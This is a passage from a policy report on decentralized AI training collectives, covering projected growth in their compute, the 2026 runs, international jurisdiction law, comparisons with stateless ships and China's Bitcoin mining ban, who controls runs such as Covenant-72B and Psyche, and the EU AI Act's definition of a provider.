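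Epoch does not expect bandwidth to stop this growth soon. Stronger compression than INTELLECT-1 used could allow a model eight times larger over the same connections, which would take about 64 times the computation because larger models also need proportionally more text. Sending data while the GPUs keep working might allow another factor of four. Epoch is less certain about hardware, and it used two earlier networks to estimate upper limits. A collective as fast as Folding@home at its peak could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, enough for a model of GPT-4's generation. Bitcoin's machines and sites cost about $30 billion, an estimate scaled up from one mining company's building costs. The same money would buy an AI site of about a gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

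These ceilings are a stronger objection to the five-year projection than Epoch's post suggests. Epoch says rapid growth could continue for three to six years. But if runs grew 20-fold a year from the size of Covenant-72B, they would reach the Folding@home ceiling in a little over a year and the Bitcoin ceiling in about three. The two trend lines do not meet until 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP, about 500 times what the Bitcoin-sized network could manage. Hardware will get cheaper in the meantime and frontier growth may slow, but a collective would still have to attract far more capital than any open network has so far.

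The world certainly has enough hardware for collectives to reach the frontier. Epoch AI counted AI chips equivalent to 15.7 million H100s, of which the largest data center held less than 2%. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading developers use probably less than half of the total. But the owners of the rest mostly have other uses or paying customers for it. Collectives would also need to grow faster than the chip supply. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so a collective growing 20-fold a year would need a rapidly increasing share. Frontier companies could supply the hardware but have little reason to, because they can afford data centers that train more efficiently. Epoch therefore thinks collectives are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

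### What happened in 2026

The year's runs have fallen short of the trend of 20-fold annual growth. From Consilience's 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, that rate would have produced a run of nearly 6 × 10^24 by December 2026. Covenant-72B, the largest run with published figures, reached less than a tenth of that. Epoch's range for the earlier runs extends to 6 × 10^23, so Covenant-72B may not have set a record, although Lidin and colleagues describe it as the largest in both size and computation.

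The most ambitious plan was for Bittensor's subnet 3, where Covenant AI had trained its model. After that team left in April, Bittensor cofounder Jacob Steeves, known as Const, rebuilt the subnet under the name Teutonic and announced that it would train a 1-trillion-parameter model (TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking*). The roadmap in that article called for models of 10 billion and 100 billion parameters first. BlockEden.xyz, a blockchain services company, nevertheless expected the trillion-parameter run in mid-to-late May, according to its blog post *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run*.

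No such run is known to have started. From June 2 to August 10, the subnet instead trained Teutonic-I, which was marketed as a 10-billion-parameter model but has 8.6 billion parameters. Contributors competed rather than training the model jointly. Each took the current best model, trained it privately by any method, and submitted the result. The new version replaced the old one only if it predicted a common sample of text better by a statistically reliable margin. There were 2,163 contests and 203 replacements. Nobody can calculate a meaningful FLOP total from the published figures, because contributors chose their own hardware, data and training time, and losing entries contributed nothing to the final model.

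Teutonic-I scored 75.3 on MMLU, eight points above Covenant-72B with about an eighth of the parameters. If the score holds up, the comparison reflects progress in data and model design more than the amount of hardware the subnet assembled. However, the model card does not name the 12 datasets in the competition or describe any check that test questions were absent from the training text, and it notes that nobody has independently reproduced the results. The rules also did not stop contributors from training on the output of a stronger model. The card of a chat model with the same name, *Teutonic 1 Chat Preview*, places its design in the lineage of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The chat model may therefore have inherited weights as well, but the card does not show that it did.

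The subnet's next model was also well short of a trillion parameters. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, a copy of the model card on a third party's account, describes a mixture of experts with 110 billion parameters, about 7.3 billion of which are used for each token. Its weights were still random in August. Training it on a trillion tokens would take about 4.4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than INTELLECT-1 took.

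Other groups also turned to smaller or different work:

- Psyche stopped pursuing scale for its own sake. In Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche*, the company planned a series of small experiments to improve its data mix, along with further training of a finished 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance. Completing Consilience's original 20 trillion tokens would have taken 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, almost twice Marin's total.
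- Pluralis followed its 8-billion-parameter run with a 13-billion-parameter one in September. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* calls it a systems test and gives 62.4 billion tokens, which makes about 4.9 × 10^21 FLOP, a sixth of the earlier run. The company's first public run, in September 2025, had used more than 1,700 consumer GPUs according to Snewin but reached only 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP, so a large crowd does not guarantee a large run.
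- Gensyn reported in December 2025 that users had trained more than two million models on its test network. These were many separate jobs, and their number gives no indication of how large a single model the network could train.

### Starting from someone else's model

A collective can avoid most of the gap by improving a strong open-weight model instead of training its own from scratch. Prime Intellect did this with INTELLECT-2, using contributors' machines, and again with INTELLECT-3, without them. *INTELLECT-3* describes two months of further training on a single cluster of 512 H200 GPUs, starting from GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Prime Intellect reported state-of-the-art results for the model's size in mathematics, code, science and reasoning. Its switch to a cluster suggests that using scattered machines no longer justified the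 extra work when enough GPUs were available in one place.

Decentralized reinforcement learning is technically promising for a group without such a cluster. Generating the attempts, the job INTELLECT-2 gave its contributors, often takes more than 90% of a reinforcement-learning run's time, according to Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs*. Pluralis has tried the same division of work, with ordinary Macs generating the attempts and a data-center GPU updating the weights. Each contributor still needs enough memory for the model and its working data, or a way to split the model. Meeting this requirement becomes harder as the best open-weight models grow.

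The starting point is also far more capable than anything a collective has trained itself. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. The lag may be longer in other areas, but this one is much shorter than the three years between Llama 2 and Covenant-72B. A collective could start from GLM-5.3 and use a tiny fraction of the computation that training it required. But most of the resulting model's ability would come from Z.ai's work, and the collective would depend on such companies continuing to release their best weights.

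## What it would mean to be outside every jurisdiction

A run may be too small for most AI laws to cover and still be within a state's reach. To be outside every national jurisdiction, a collective would have to be beyond the authority of every state, and lawyers divide that authority into three kinds:

- Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make rules. A parliament uses it when it requires developers to report large training runs.
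- Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority of a state's courts to hear a case and decide it.
- Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel obedience, for example by arresting a person, seizing a machine or inspecting a building.

States can regulate much conduct abroad, but they can generally enforce their rules only at home, as Ryngaert's *International jurisdiction law* explains. The classic statement is the 1927 *Lotus* case, in which an international court held that no state may exercise its power on another's territory unless a treaty or custom permits it. The limits on courts come mostly from each country's own law. A court may decide a case against someone abroad, but other countries can refuse to recognize the judgment.

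To make rules for someone, a state needs a genuine connection with the person or the conduct. Suppose a Canadian citizen living in Germany rents a GPU in Finland and uses it to help train a model. Four grounds matter most:

| Ground | Connection required | Possible claim |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Part of the conduct happens in the state | Finland, where the GPU runs, and Germany, where the contributor controls it |
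| Nationality | The person or company belongs to the state | Canada |
| Effects | Conduct abroad has a substantial effect in the state | France, if the group sells the model there and it harms customers |
| Protection | Conduct abroad threatens the state's security or government | Japan, if the group builds the model to attack Japanese government computers |

None of these grounds takes priority over the others, so all five states could regulate the same run.

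The effects ground is the most contested, especially online. The table's word "substantial" comes from an American restatement of the law that *Extraterritoriality's Empire* describes as influential, but courts apply the idea differently. In 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo!, an American company, to take steps against the sale of Nazi merchandise on its auction site, although the servers were in the United States and the site mainly served Americans. According to Oxman's *Jurisdiction of States* (2007), US courts generally ask whether the activity was aimed at the place claiming jurisdiction. Open-weight models raise the same disagreement, because people can download them almost anywhere, even if the developers had no particular country in mind.

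A brief technical contact is also a doubtful basis for claiming jurisdiction. Ryngaert gives the example of someone whose email happens to pass through a server in the United States, and who could hardly have foreseen that American law would apply. Covenant-72B's contributors all stored their updates with Cloudflare, and a country that only hosted some of those files would have a similarly weak connection to the training run.

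### The argument that a collective escapes

Nous Research describes Psyche as "censorship-resistant", which is a more modest claim than being beyond the law. The argument that a collective escapes every state needs four premises:

1. The run has no single place, so it is not on any state's territory.
2. The machines have no single owner, so no state can claim the run through its owner's nationality.
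3. The collective is not a legal person, so there is nobody to sue or fine.
4. No one is able to stop the run, so an order to stop it would be pointless.

Most decentralized runs do not happen in any single country, but that does not put them outside every jurisdiction. A state can claim territorial jurisdiction when only part of the conduct happens there. Oxman gives the example of a fraudster in one country who persuades people in a second to send money to a third. INTELLECT-1 had machines in five countries, so five states had a territorial claim. Putting the machines at sea or in orbit would do little to avoid jurisdiction, since the state that registers a ship or spacecraft has jurisdiction over it.

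Having many owners also exposes a collective to more claims of jurisdiction. Nearly every contributor has a nationality, and any who are stateless are still subject to the law of the country they live in. A company can be connected to the state where it is incorporated, the state where it has its headquarters, and sometimes the state where its controlling owners are. The United States applies some of its sanctions to foreign companies under American control, although other governments have protested.

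The lack of a legal person is a more serious obstacle, because a government cannot fine or dissolve an organization that does not legally exist. It can still regulate the individuals involved, for example by forbidding residents to contribute GPUs to a certain run, but it then has to find them. The blockchain identities in Covenant-72B's record do not reveal anyone's name or country. Cloudflare presumably had account details for the contributors' storage, and a government could order the company to hand them over. Ryngaert finds it unsettled whether international law allows such orders when the data is stored abroad.

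Developers hope to build a network whose training runs nobody could stop, but they have not yet built one. Even if they succeeded, a state could still forbid people to take part and punish those it caught, as states do with many other activities they cannot stop completely.

The gap is in enforcement. Suppose a state outlaws a training run that has 20 nodes, three of them on its territory. Its police can seize those three, but it needs help from foreign governments to reach the other 17, and they may refuse if the run is legal under their own law. Some governments have even passed blocking statutes, which forbid their nationals to cooperate with particular foreign laws. The state could try to break into the other machines remotely, but Ryngaert thinks this would probably violate international law, because few states openly claim a right to do it.

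Designing a training run to escape regulation could give a state a new ground for claiming jurisdiction over its organizers. States occasionally regulate people abroad who have set up an artificial arrangement to avoid their laws. Ryngaert considers this ground permissible but rare, and it does not extend to people with no other connection to the state.

A collective can therefore be within many jurisdictions at once and still be hard for any one state to stop. Stateless ships and Bitcoin mining are useful comparisons because governments have had to deal with both.

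### Ships without nationality

The high seas belong to no state, so jurisdiction there depends on a ship's nationality. A ship has the nationality of the state that registers it, and that state has jurisdiction over the ship and everyone on board. Other states normally may not interfere with it. A ship that sails under two flags is treated as having no nationality.

A ship becomes more vulnerable when it loses its nationality. Under Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship of any state may board a vessel on the high seas if it reasonably suspects that the vessel is stateless. The same right applies to suspected pirates, whom any state may also arrest and try. Governments disagree about whether they may prosecute people on a stateless ship that has no further connection to the prosecuting state, but the ship has no flag state to object to the boarding.

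Comparing a collective that has no home state to a stateless ship makes the collective look easier to stop than it is. The collective's machines are on land, within some state's territory. A GPU in Finland is subject to Finnish law, but Finland's sovereignty also keeps foreign police from coming in to switch it off. Seizing one node also leaves the rest of a training run working, whereas a single boarding party can stop a ship.

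Flags of convenience are a closer parallel. Shipowners who use them register their vessels in countries with light regulation, and a coordinator could incorporate in a permissive country for the same reason. But a ship on the high seas is mainly under its flag state's jurisdiction, while a collective's contributors would still be subject to the laws of the countries where they live and keep their machines.

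### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin miners run machines that guess numbers until one miner earns the right to add the next block of entries to the blockchain and collect new coins. In September 2019, China had 75.5% of the network's hashrate, the total number of guesses per second. In June 2021, its government told banks to stop facilitating cryptocurrency transactions and banned mining, according to BBC's *US leads Bitcoin mining as China ban takes effect*.

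Global hashrate fell 38% that month. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) notes that this was roughly China's share just before the crackdown, which suggests that Chinese miners switched off together. The drop is good evidence that the ban worked at first, because the network's total does not depend on where miners say they are. Figures for individual countries are less certain. The first three columns of the table use data from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, and the last uses separate estimates by Hashrate Index, a mining data service.

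| Share of global hashrate | Before the ban | August 2021 | January 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | about 38% | 0% (reported) | 21.1% | 12.2% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 36.7% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% | about 1.6% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% | 17.2% |

Some of the mining moved abroad. Global hashrate rose by 20% in July and August, which Rauchs took as a sign that owners had set up some of their machines overseas. If that rise started from the reduced level, about a third of the lost mining had returned by the end of August. US hashrate grew by more than 60% between June and August, although some of that may have come from new machines. By late December global hashrate had almost returned to its earlier level, and in February 2022 it set a record.

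China's reported share then jumped from zero in August to 22.3% in September. In *Bitcoin mining* (2022), the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubts that miners could have built so many hidden sites in a month. It thinks it more likely that many had kept working in secret and used virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a connection through another place, to appear to be abroad. Some of the recorded move out of China and back therefore never happened, though nobody knows exactly how much.

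Mining has continued in China since the ban. The country's share of global hashrate was 14.1% in late 2025, according to Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025), and a Reuters report carried by GulfBase (2025) linked the comeback to cheap electricity and a boom in data centers. By mid-2026 the share was 12.2%, still the world's third largest. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, attributes the recent decline partly to enforcement in the Xinjiang region. Five years after the ban, China's share was about a third of its earlier level, though growth in other countries also contributed to that fall.

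Moving abroad only put miners under other governments. Kazakhstan became a major destination in 2021, then raised taxes on mining, rationed electricity and cracked down on unregistered operators. Its share of global mining is now less than a tenth of what it was in August 2021.

AI training would be easier to disrupt than Bitcoin mining in several ways. Mining machines work separately and exchange little data, so a miner can easily hide behind a VPN. Covenant-72B's contributors had to download tens of gigabytes every round, which is harder to disguise. Losing machines also disrupts training more. INTELLECT-1 had to go back to a saved copy when four of its twelve nodes disappeared. Training also needs people to make decisions, as when Covenant AI's team changed the learning rates partway through its run. Arresting that team might have ended the run even if every contributor had stayed.

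GPU owners also have different incentives from Bitcoin miners. Bitcoin mining machines are useless for other work, so Chinese miners had to move them, hide them or give up their investment. GPU owners can find other customers, and most would have little reason to break the law for one training run.

A training run, however, only has to last until the model is finished. Bitcoin took about six months to recover, twice as long as the whole Covenant-72B run. An early ban could therefore delay a run badly, although contributors elsewhere could restart it from a saved copy. A ban after the weights were public would achieve very little.

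China also acted alone. A joint ban by the United States, Russia and China, which together had about 66% of Bitcoin's hashrate in 2026, could have disrupted the network much more. Bitcoin's recovery shows that a network can survive a ban by its largest host, but no network has yet faced one by all of its main hosts.

### Should anyone be able to stop a run?

Supporters of decentralized training worry about the companies that control AI now. Nous Research argues that when only large corporations can afford to train advanced models, those models will almost certainly follow "a closed entity's vision for 'alignment'", meaning one company's idea of how AI should behave. It wants Psyche to produce models that no single entity controls. Kryś and colleagues list possible benefits of decentralization without taking a side on whether it is good. Cheap, collectively owned models could make people and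 countries less dependent on a few providers. People with private data, such as recordings from cars, might let a model learn from it without giving the data to a central company or sending it across a border.

Most of these benefits do not require a run that nobody can stop. Teams were in charge of INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, and they released the weights to the public. Censorship resistance does require such a run, because a government that can halt a dangerous run can also halt one whose model would answer questions the government wants to suppress. Supporters can also argue that a team in charge is a weak safeguard against concentrated power, because a government can pressure the team and investors can change its plans.

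Critics answer that a network able to resist censors could also resist legitimate authorities, such as a court trying to stop a run that is producing a model capable of helping people build weapons. Kryś and colleagues warn that a true peer-to-peer network could leave nobody accountable and no obvious way to intervene. They see this as a bigger change than the release of open weights. Anyone can download a large open-weight model, but running it for many users takes specialized chips, usually in data centers that a government can find. If a collective also pooled machines to run the model, that point of control would disappear. They add that Long, whose company Pluralis builds such networks, had recognized the lack of an off-switch as a problem, but that nobody had a clear solution.

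Training runs may also become harder to find. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), regulating AI through computing power depends on the ability to detect large training runs and deny people access to chips. Software has recognized AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as electricity use and network traffic, but it becomes less accurate when the work is spread across several providers. A customer refused by one provider can also divide the work among others, including providers in other countries.

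Researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz think such fears are overstated. They told Transformer for *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power to train a frontier model, even across many sites, so governments have few companies to watch. This is a good answer for frontier runs, but it mainly concerns large companies linking their own data centers. It is less reassuring about a collective that starts from a strong open-weight model and needs far less computation to give it a dangerous skill. Transformer also notes that a shift to reinforcement learning could make training harder to track.

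Kryś and colleagues suggest judging decentralized training by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what already exists. If collectives stay far behind the frontier and defenses improve, governments may not need to intervene. Stopping Covenant-72B, for example, would have prevented little harm, because people could already download more capable models. But making training unstoppable also adds little benefit, because a model is already very hard to censor once many people have copied its weights. It helps only if someone would otherwise prevent the model from being finished, which is also when a government with a good reason to intervene would most need to be able to. A coordinator can give up the power to stop a run later, but a network built without that power may be unable to add it once its models become dangerous.

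## Who controls a run, and where they are

Whether a government can stop a training run depends largely on who controls the run. Six powers indicate who has control: choosing the model and data, admitting contributors, changing the code, paying rewards, pausing the run, and publishing the weights. These powers are a better guide than a promoter's description of the network as open. Someone who has used one of them clearly holds it. Prime Intellect changed INTELLECT-1's data mix late in the run, and Covenant AI changed the learning rates for Covenant-72B.

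The table applies the list to the four cases, using Consilience to represent Psyche. The last column is a guess at how a network without an operator would work.

| Power | INTELLECT-1 | Psyche (Consilience) | Covenant-72B | Network without an operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the model and data | Prime Intellect | Nous Research | Covenant AI | Founders before launch, node owners afterwards |
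| Admitting contributors | Prime Intellect | Nous Research | Anyone with the hardware could submit work; a validator chose whose work counted | Automatic rules |
| Changing the code | Prime Intellect | Nous Research for the training software; unclear for the smart contract | Covenant AI for the training software; holders of three Opentensor Foundation keys for the blockchain | Node owners, by choosing which version to run |
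| Paying rewards | None; contributors were sponsors | Nous Research planned to introduce them | Bittensor's software, using validators' scores | Automatic rules |
| Pausing the run | Prime Intellect | Smart contract for routine pauses; unclear for others | Covenant AI in practice | Nobody |
| Publishing the weights | Prime Intellect | Nous Research, with contributors uploading copies during the run | Covenant AI | Anyone with a complete copy |

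Prime Intellect controlled the INTELLECT-1 run, and contributors could do little except withdraw their own machines. According to Jaghouar and colleagues, all the nodes communicated through one private network, and each sent a signal to a central store every two seconds. The software removed any node that sent no signal for six seconds. The team built this system to cope with crashes, but it also gave the run a central point that somebody could shut down.

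Covenant-72B depended on two organizations. Covenant AI designed the training and released the model, but contributors were paid through Bittensor, a blockchain that the Opentensor Foundation had created and could still change. The two organizations later quarreled publicly, and their dispute is the best available evidence of how much control an organization can keep over a network that anyone may join.

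### Psyche and its smart contract

Psyche is harder to classify because a program, its smart contract, does some of the coordinating. According to Nous Research, the contract keeps the list of participants, supplies the random numbers used to assign training data, and moves the run from one phase to the next. Without needing anyone's approval, it pauses the run at regular intervals so that newcomers can download the model, and whenever too few nodes are connected.

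Ending a run early or changing what it trains takes a human decision. On Solana, whoever holds a key called the upgrade authority can replace a program's code, unless the developers have given up that key. In its description of Psyche, Nous does not say who holds the system's key or who can order a run to pause.

People at Nous Research decided which runs to start on Psyche. The company moved on from Consilience with most of the planned training undone and chose the experiments that came next. Its post announcing those experiments described Psyche's runs as having "no human intermediary", which may be true of the steps within a run.

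Nous Research also decided who could take part. Its *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* describes a plan to screen GPU owners centrally and admit only those on an approved list, then open admission later. Anyone interested had to write to the company. An earlier test of the same software, in 2024, used machines from Oracle, Northern Data, Lambda Labs, Crusoe and the Andromeda Cluster, and a court could easily find most suppliers of that kind.

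Even using a blockchain was a choice. Nous cofounder Karan Malhotra told SiliconANGLE (2025) that much of the research team had at first opposed it. Nous could presumably coordinate its next run without one. Other groups might also start their own runs on Psyche, in which case they would coordinate the training using software Nous wrote.

### Where the organizations are

Prime Intellect is the easiest to locate. Axios' *Pro Rata Premium First Look* (2026) lists it as a San Francisco company, and SiliconANGLE's *Prime Intellect raises $130M at $1B valuation for its AI training platform* (2026) gives its corporate name as Prime Intellect Inc. Radical Ventures led its July 2026 funding round, and the investment arms of Nvidia, Intel and Dell took part. The company reported more than 6,000 customers and over $100 million in annualized revenue in *$130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence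 Stack*, so it has a great deal to lose by ignoring an American court.

Nous is also an American company. Nous Research's *Terms of Service*, last updated in November 2026, identifies it as Nous Research, Inc., a Delaware corporation. The terms apply California law, send most disputes to arbitration in Cupertino and name the federal courts in San Francisco. They cover the company's chat service and several other products but do not list Psyche, so a Psyche contributor may not have agreed to them. The company is subject to American law either way, and it lists Psyche among its products on its website.

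Covenant AI's team is public, but where the company is legally based is less obvious. Lidin and colleagues name nine authors, including the founder, Samuel Dare, but give no country or corporate form for the company. Two of the authors work at Mila in Quebec, which connects them, though not necessarily Covenant AI, to Canada. A government that wanted to act against the company could start with its members. The Opentensor Foundation's powers are likewise better documented than its place of registration.

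The technical documentation of Pluralis and Gensyn does not establish a legal seat for either, but it does show where Pluralis's contributors are likely to be. Pluralis's *Contributor Join Flow* explains that an authorization service identifies each contributor through a Hugging Face account. The service also rejects machines that take 80 milliseconds or more to exchange a signal with the existing nodes. Those nodes are in North America, and Pluralis's *Quick Start* warns that the service routinely rejects machines elsewhere. A project that wants contributors worldwide can therefore end up with nearly all its machines under the jurisdiction of two or three governments. Gensyn has moved the products from its test network into an archive, so there may be little training there to control now.

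### Why projects set up offshore foundations

Many cryptocurrency projects pair an ordinary company with a foundation registered elsewhere, often in the Cayman Islands. The company employs the developers and takes money from investors. The foundation usually holds a reserve of tokens, pays grants and looks after the voting system. EigenFoundation's *Terms of Service* (2025), for example, name a Cayman Islands foundation company as the operator of a project's website and governance forum.

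A Cayman foundation company is attractive partly because it can exist without shareholders, which offers some reassurance to token buyers who may worry that a company will run the network for its investors. The foundation also gives the project a legal person that can sign contracts and own property, which an unregistered DAO generally cannot do. The Cayman Islands have no corporate income tax. Founders may also hope that separating the foundation from the company makes the token look less like an investment in the company, although a regulator can look beyond the legal structure to see who does the work.

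A foundation complicates enforcement, because a claimant who wants the token reserve may have to go to a Cayman court. But it also adds a state with jurisdiction and a party that can be sued. The Nexus Foundation, another project's Cayman foundation, accepts legal responsibility for users' personal data in its *Privacy Policy* and gives an address at a corporate services firm. Its staff may work elsewhere, but legal papers can be delivered to that address.

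Control of a training run depends mainly on who holds the keys. If engineers in California can change the code, a California court can give them orders, regardless of what the foundation owns. If the foundation's directors hold the keys and act independently, an order against the company may not be enough.

It is uncertain how far this applies to the collectives. Lidin and colleagues evaluated a copy of Consilience from a Hugging Face account named PsycheFoundation. The name suggests a company paired with a foundation, but users choose their own account names, so it does not prove that a registered foundation exists. The Opentensor Foundation is a real organization with direct power over Bittensor.

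### The Bittensor dispute

On April 9, 2026, about a month after announcing Covenant-72B, Covenant AI left Bittensor. Dare accused Jacob Steeves, a cofounder of the network, of controlling it while telling the public that nobody controlled it. The Block reported that Dare called the arrangement "decentralization theatre" and said Steeves had punished Covenant AI in four ways. Steeves replied the next day. The table gives both sides, with his answers taken from The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

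| Dare's accusation | Steeves's answer | What it shows about control |
|---|---|---|
| Steeves suspended token payments to Covenant AI's subnets. | He had no power to do so. He sold some of his tokens in the subnets, which affected payments as any sale would. | A holder can reduce a team's income without any special authority. |
| He took away the team's power to moderate its chat channels. | He briefly stopped Dare from deleting criticism, then restored the power. | Steeves had authority over the channels, though not thereby over training. |
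| He "deprecated" (retired) the subnets' infrastructure. | He did not know what this meant. | Little, without more detail. |
| He timed large, visible token sales to put pressure on the team. | The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. | The size and purpose of the sales remain in dispute. |

Steeves also said that the subnets were not running when he sold and were destroying nearly all the rewards meant for contributors. If so, he had an ordinary reason to sell.

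Steeves's answer about payments leaves out the most important power, which is the ability to upgrade Bittensor's software and change its rules. A group called the Triumvirate holds that power. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, the group acts through a multisig (an account that needs signatures from several keys), and all three keys belong to the Opentensor Foundation. Whoever controls enough of those keys could presumably rewrite the payment rules. Steeves may therefore be right that he cannot suspend payments alone, but he did not respond to Dare's claim that he effectively controls the Triumvirate.

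A website called Tao Papers published evidence for that claim on the day Covenant AI left. Unchained's *Covenant AI Calls Bittensor Decentralization Theatre, Exits Network as TAO Falls 15%* reports that the site used leaked documents and blockchain records to argue that 38 of 41 upgrades since 2023 had come from infrastructure under Steeves's control. The other two signers allegedly approved them within minutes and without public discussion. If the records are accurate, Steeves started nearly every upgrade. The quick signatures are weaker evidence, because the signers could have already agreed on the changes in private.

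Bittensor's documentation supports the more general part of Dare's complaint. *Governance* (2024) described the members of the Triumvirate as foundation employees whose proposals needed a majority in a Senate of leading validators. By mid-2026 the developers had removed the Senate's voting system from the software, and there was no voting on the blockchain. The Triumvirate's three keyholders therefore faced fewer formal checks than in 2024, although the foundation said it planned to hand control to the community.

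A planned replacement would let up to 32 subnet owners and validators review what the Triumvirate approves, and a majority could cancel a change. Taostats (2026), a Bittensor data service, describes the aim as taking decisions away from "a centralized team at the Opentensor Foundation", which implies that such a team has been making them. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* reported in May that the new system would arrive over the summer. In August, Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) still listed it as undeployed and warned that it would add no check on the Triumvirate until the reviewers' seats were filled. Steeves's separate plan to tie control of a subnet to locked tokens also needed a privileged transaction before anyone could take one over.

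Several subnet owners defended Steeves. One wrote that their project would never have existed without his support, which is a reason not to treat them as a neutral witness. In TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit*, Will, a cofounder of the subnet Bitcast, made the more substantial argument that a subnet is a network of contributors, so training can continue without its founder.

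Events partly supported this. Covenant AI's subnets restarted from public code without the company's staff, and by June the one that had trained Covenant-72B was training a new model. Investors had been less confident. MyToken's *Covenant AI Leaves Bittensor and the Ecosystem Takes a Hit* reported that the tokens of the company's three subnets lost between 57% and 68% of their value within hours. Because one team left, contributors who had kept their rewards in those tokens lost more than half the value of those rewards.

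Steeves predicted that the departure would produce the first "headless" subnets, which run without an owner in charge. But he rebuilt subnet 3 himself, so one identifiable coordinator replaced another.

### Whether a court order would end a run

If a US federal court finds a training run unlawful and orders the coordinating company to stop, the order binds the company, its officers and employees, and anyone who knows about the order and acts together with them. The company can face escalating fines if it disobeys. How much the order achieves depends on which of the six powers the company holds.

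A court order against Prime Intellect would almost certainly have been enough to stop the INTELLECT-1 run. The company could have closed the private network and told its sponsors to stop. Sponsors abroad might have been outside the court's reach, but they had joined to help Prime Intellect, and most would have had little reason to continue without it.

Psyche would probably stop too. An order could require Nous to use any authority it has over the smart contract. Even if Nous had none, it could withdraw its own machines and ask its approved contributors to leave, and once too few nodes remained, the contract would make the rest wait. The record of the run would stay on Solana, but no training would take place. This may change if Nous opens admission to everyone, because some of the remaining nodes could then belong to people it has never dealt with.

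An order against Covenant AI during Covenant-72B would have been less certain to work. It would have removed the people who prepared the data and adjusted the training, and progress would probably have suffered quickly. But contributors could have kept submitting work as long as a validator scored it and Bittensor paid for it. A court might have needed further orders against the validator, the Opentensor Foundation's keyholders or Cloudflare, which stored everyone's updates. Each order would have raised its own jurisdictional questions, although Cloudflare at least is an American company.

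With no operator, the court would have nobody to send the first order to. It would have to start with the owners of the nodes and the companies that host them, one country at a time.

Stopping a training run does not remove files that have already been published. Prime Intellect published INTELLECT-1's code, data, finished weights and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Covenant AI released its checkpoints under the irrevocable Apache license, so the company could not withdraw permission from people who already had copies. A court could order Hugging Face to take the files down, but that would not delete them from other people's computers. On Psyche, contributors upload a checkpoint at regular intervals, so a partly trained model may be public well before the run ends.

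The later the order arrives, the more useful the remains are. In Consilience's first tests, the model scored no better than chance on MMLU, and an order that early in a run would leave little of use. Near the end of a run, the latest checkpoint may be almost as capable as the finished model. An order against Pluralis could leave less behind, since its contributors would have only slices of the model, which are useless separately.

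Someone who wanted to repeat a stopped run from the beginning would still need hardware and money. Covenant-72B's accepted contributors together used an average of at least 136 B200 GPUs at a time for about three months. That is roughly 290,000 GPU-hours, or $1.2 million at an assumed rental price of $4 an hour. Many companies and some individuals could pay that, and continuing from a late checkpoint would cost much less. The new run would also need someone to choose the data, run a validator and decide when the model was ready. Whoever did those jobs would be the new coordinator, and a court could issue its next order to them.

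## Who counts as the developer under AI law

AI laws require developers to publish documents and report incidents before any lawsuit begins, so they have to define the responsible party in advance. A court can instead look for the person in charge after someone complains about a training run. The EU places the publishing and reporting duties on whoever develops a model and puts it on the market. California and New York place them on whoever trained the model or started the training. OpenAI fits both definitions, but in a collective they can apply to different people or to nobody.

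### The EU's definition of a provider

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can competently do many different tasks. A provider of such a model is "a natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body" that develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. This definition applies wherever the provider is based and even if the model is free.

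The words "other body" matter most for collectives. The definition lists legal persons separately, so these words presumably cover groups that never registered as legal persons. A DAO or an informal research team could therefore be a provider, though it would still need some organization, such as members who make decisions together. The smart contract that Nous Research calls the coordinator of a Psyche run could not be a provider, because a program is neither a person nor a body.

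The clearest guidance on collectives is one example in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). If a "collaborative or consortium" has different people or organizations develop a model for it and then places the model on the market, "usually the coordinator of the collaborative or the consortium is the provider". The group itself might be the provider instead, and the Commission will decide case by case.

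A popular summary, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), adds that who counts as the developer depends partly on contracts. The Commission's passage does not mention contracts, which helps a regulator, since contributors to an open network may never have signed one. But the Commission's example assumes that an organized group publishes the model, so it does not cover a model that many people train and someone unconnected to them releases. The guidelines are also not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, although the Commission will base its enforcement on its own reading.

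Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time "in the course of a commercial activity". Uploading it to a public site for download can be enough. The European Commission treats a developer who uploads a model to someone else's site as the provider, so Hugging Face does not become responsible for every model it hosts. Distribution can be commercial even if the model is free. A startup that gives away a model to attract customers is probably engaged in commercial activity, while a hobbyist who posts weights for fun has a better argument for exemption.

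A developer outside the EU can avoid being the provider by clearly ruling out distribution and use there. Ignoring the EU is not enough. If the developer has excluded the EU and another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, that company becomes the provider. Covenant-72B's Apache license lets anyone use the model, so Covenant AI could hardly claim to have excluded the EU.

### What open-source release changes

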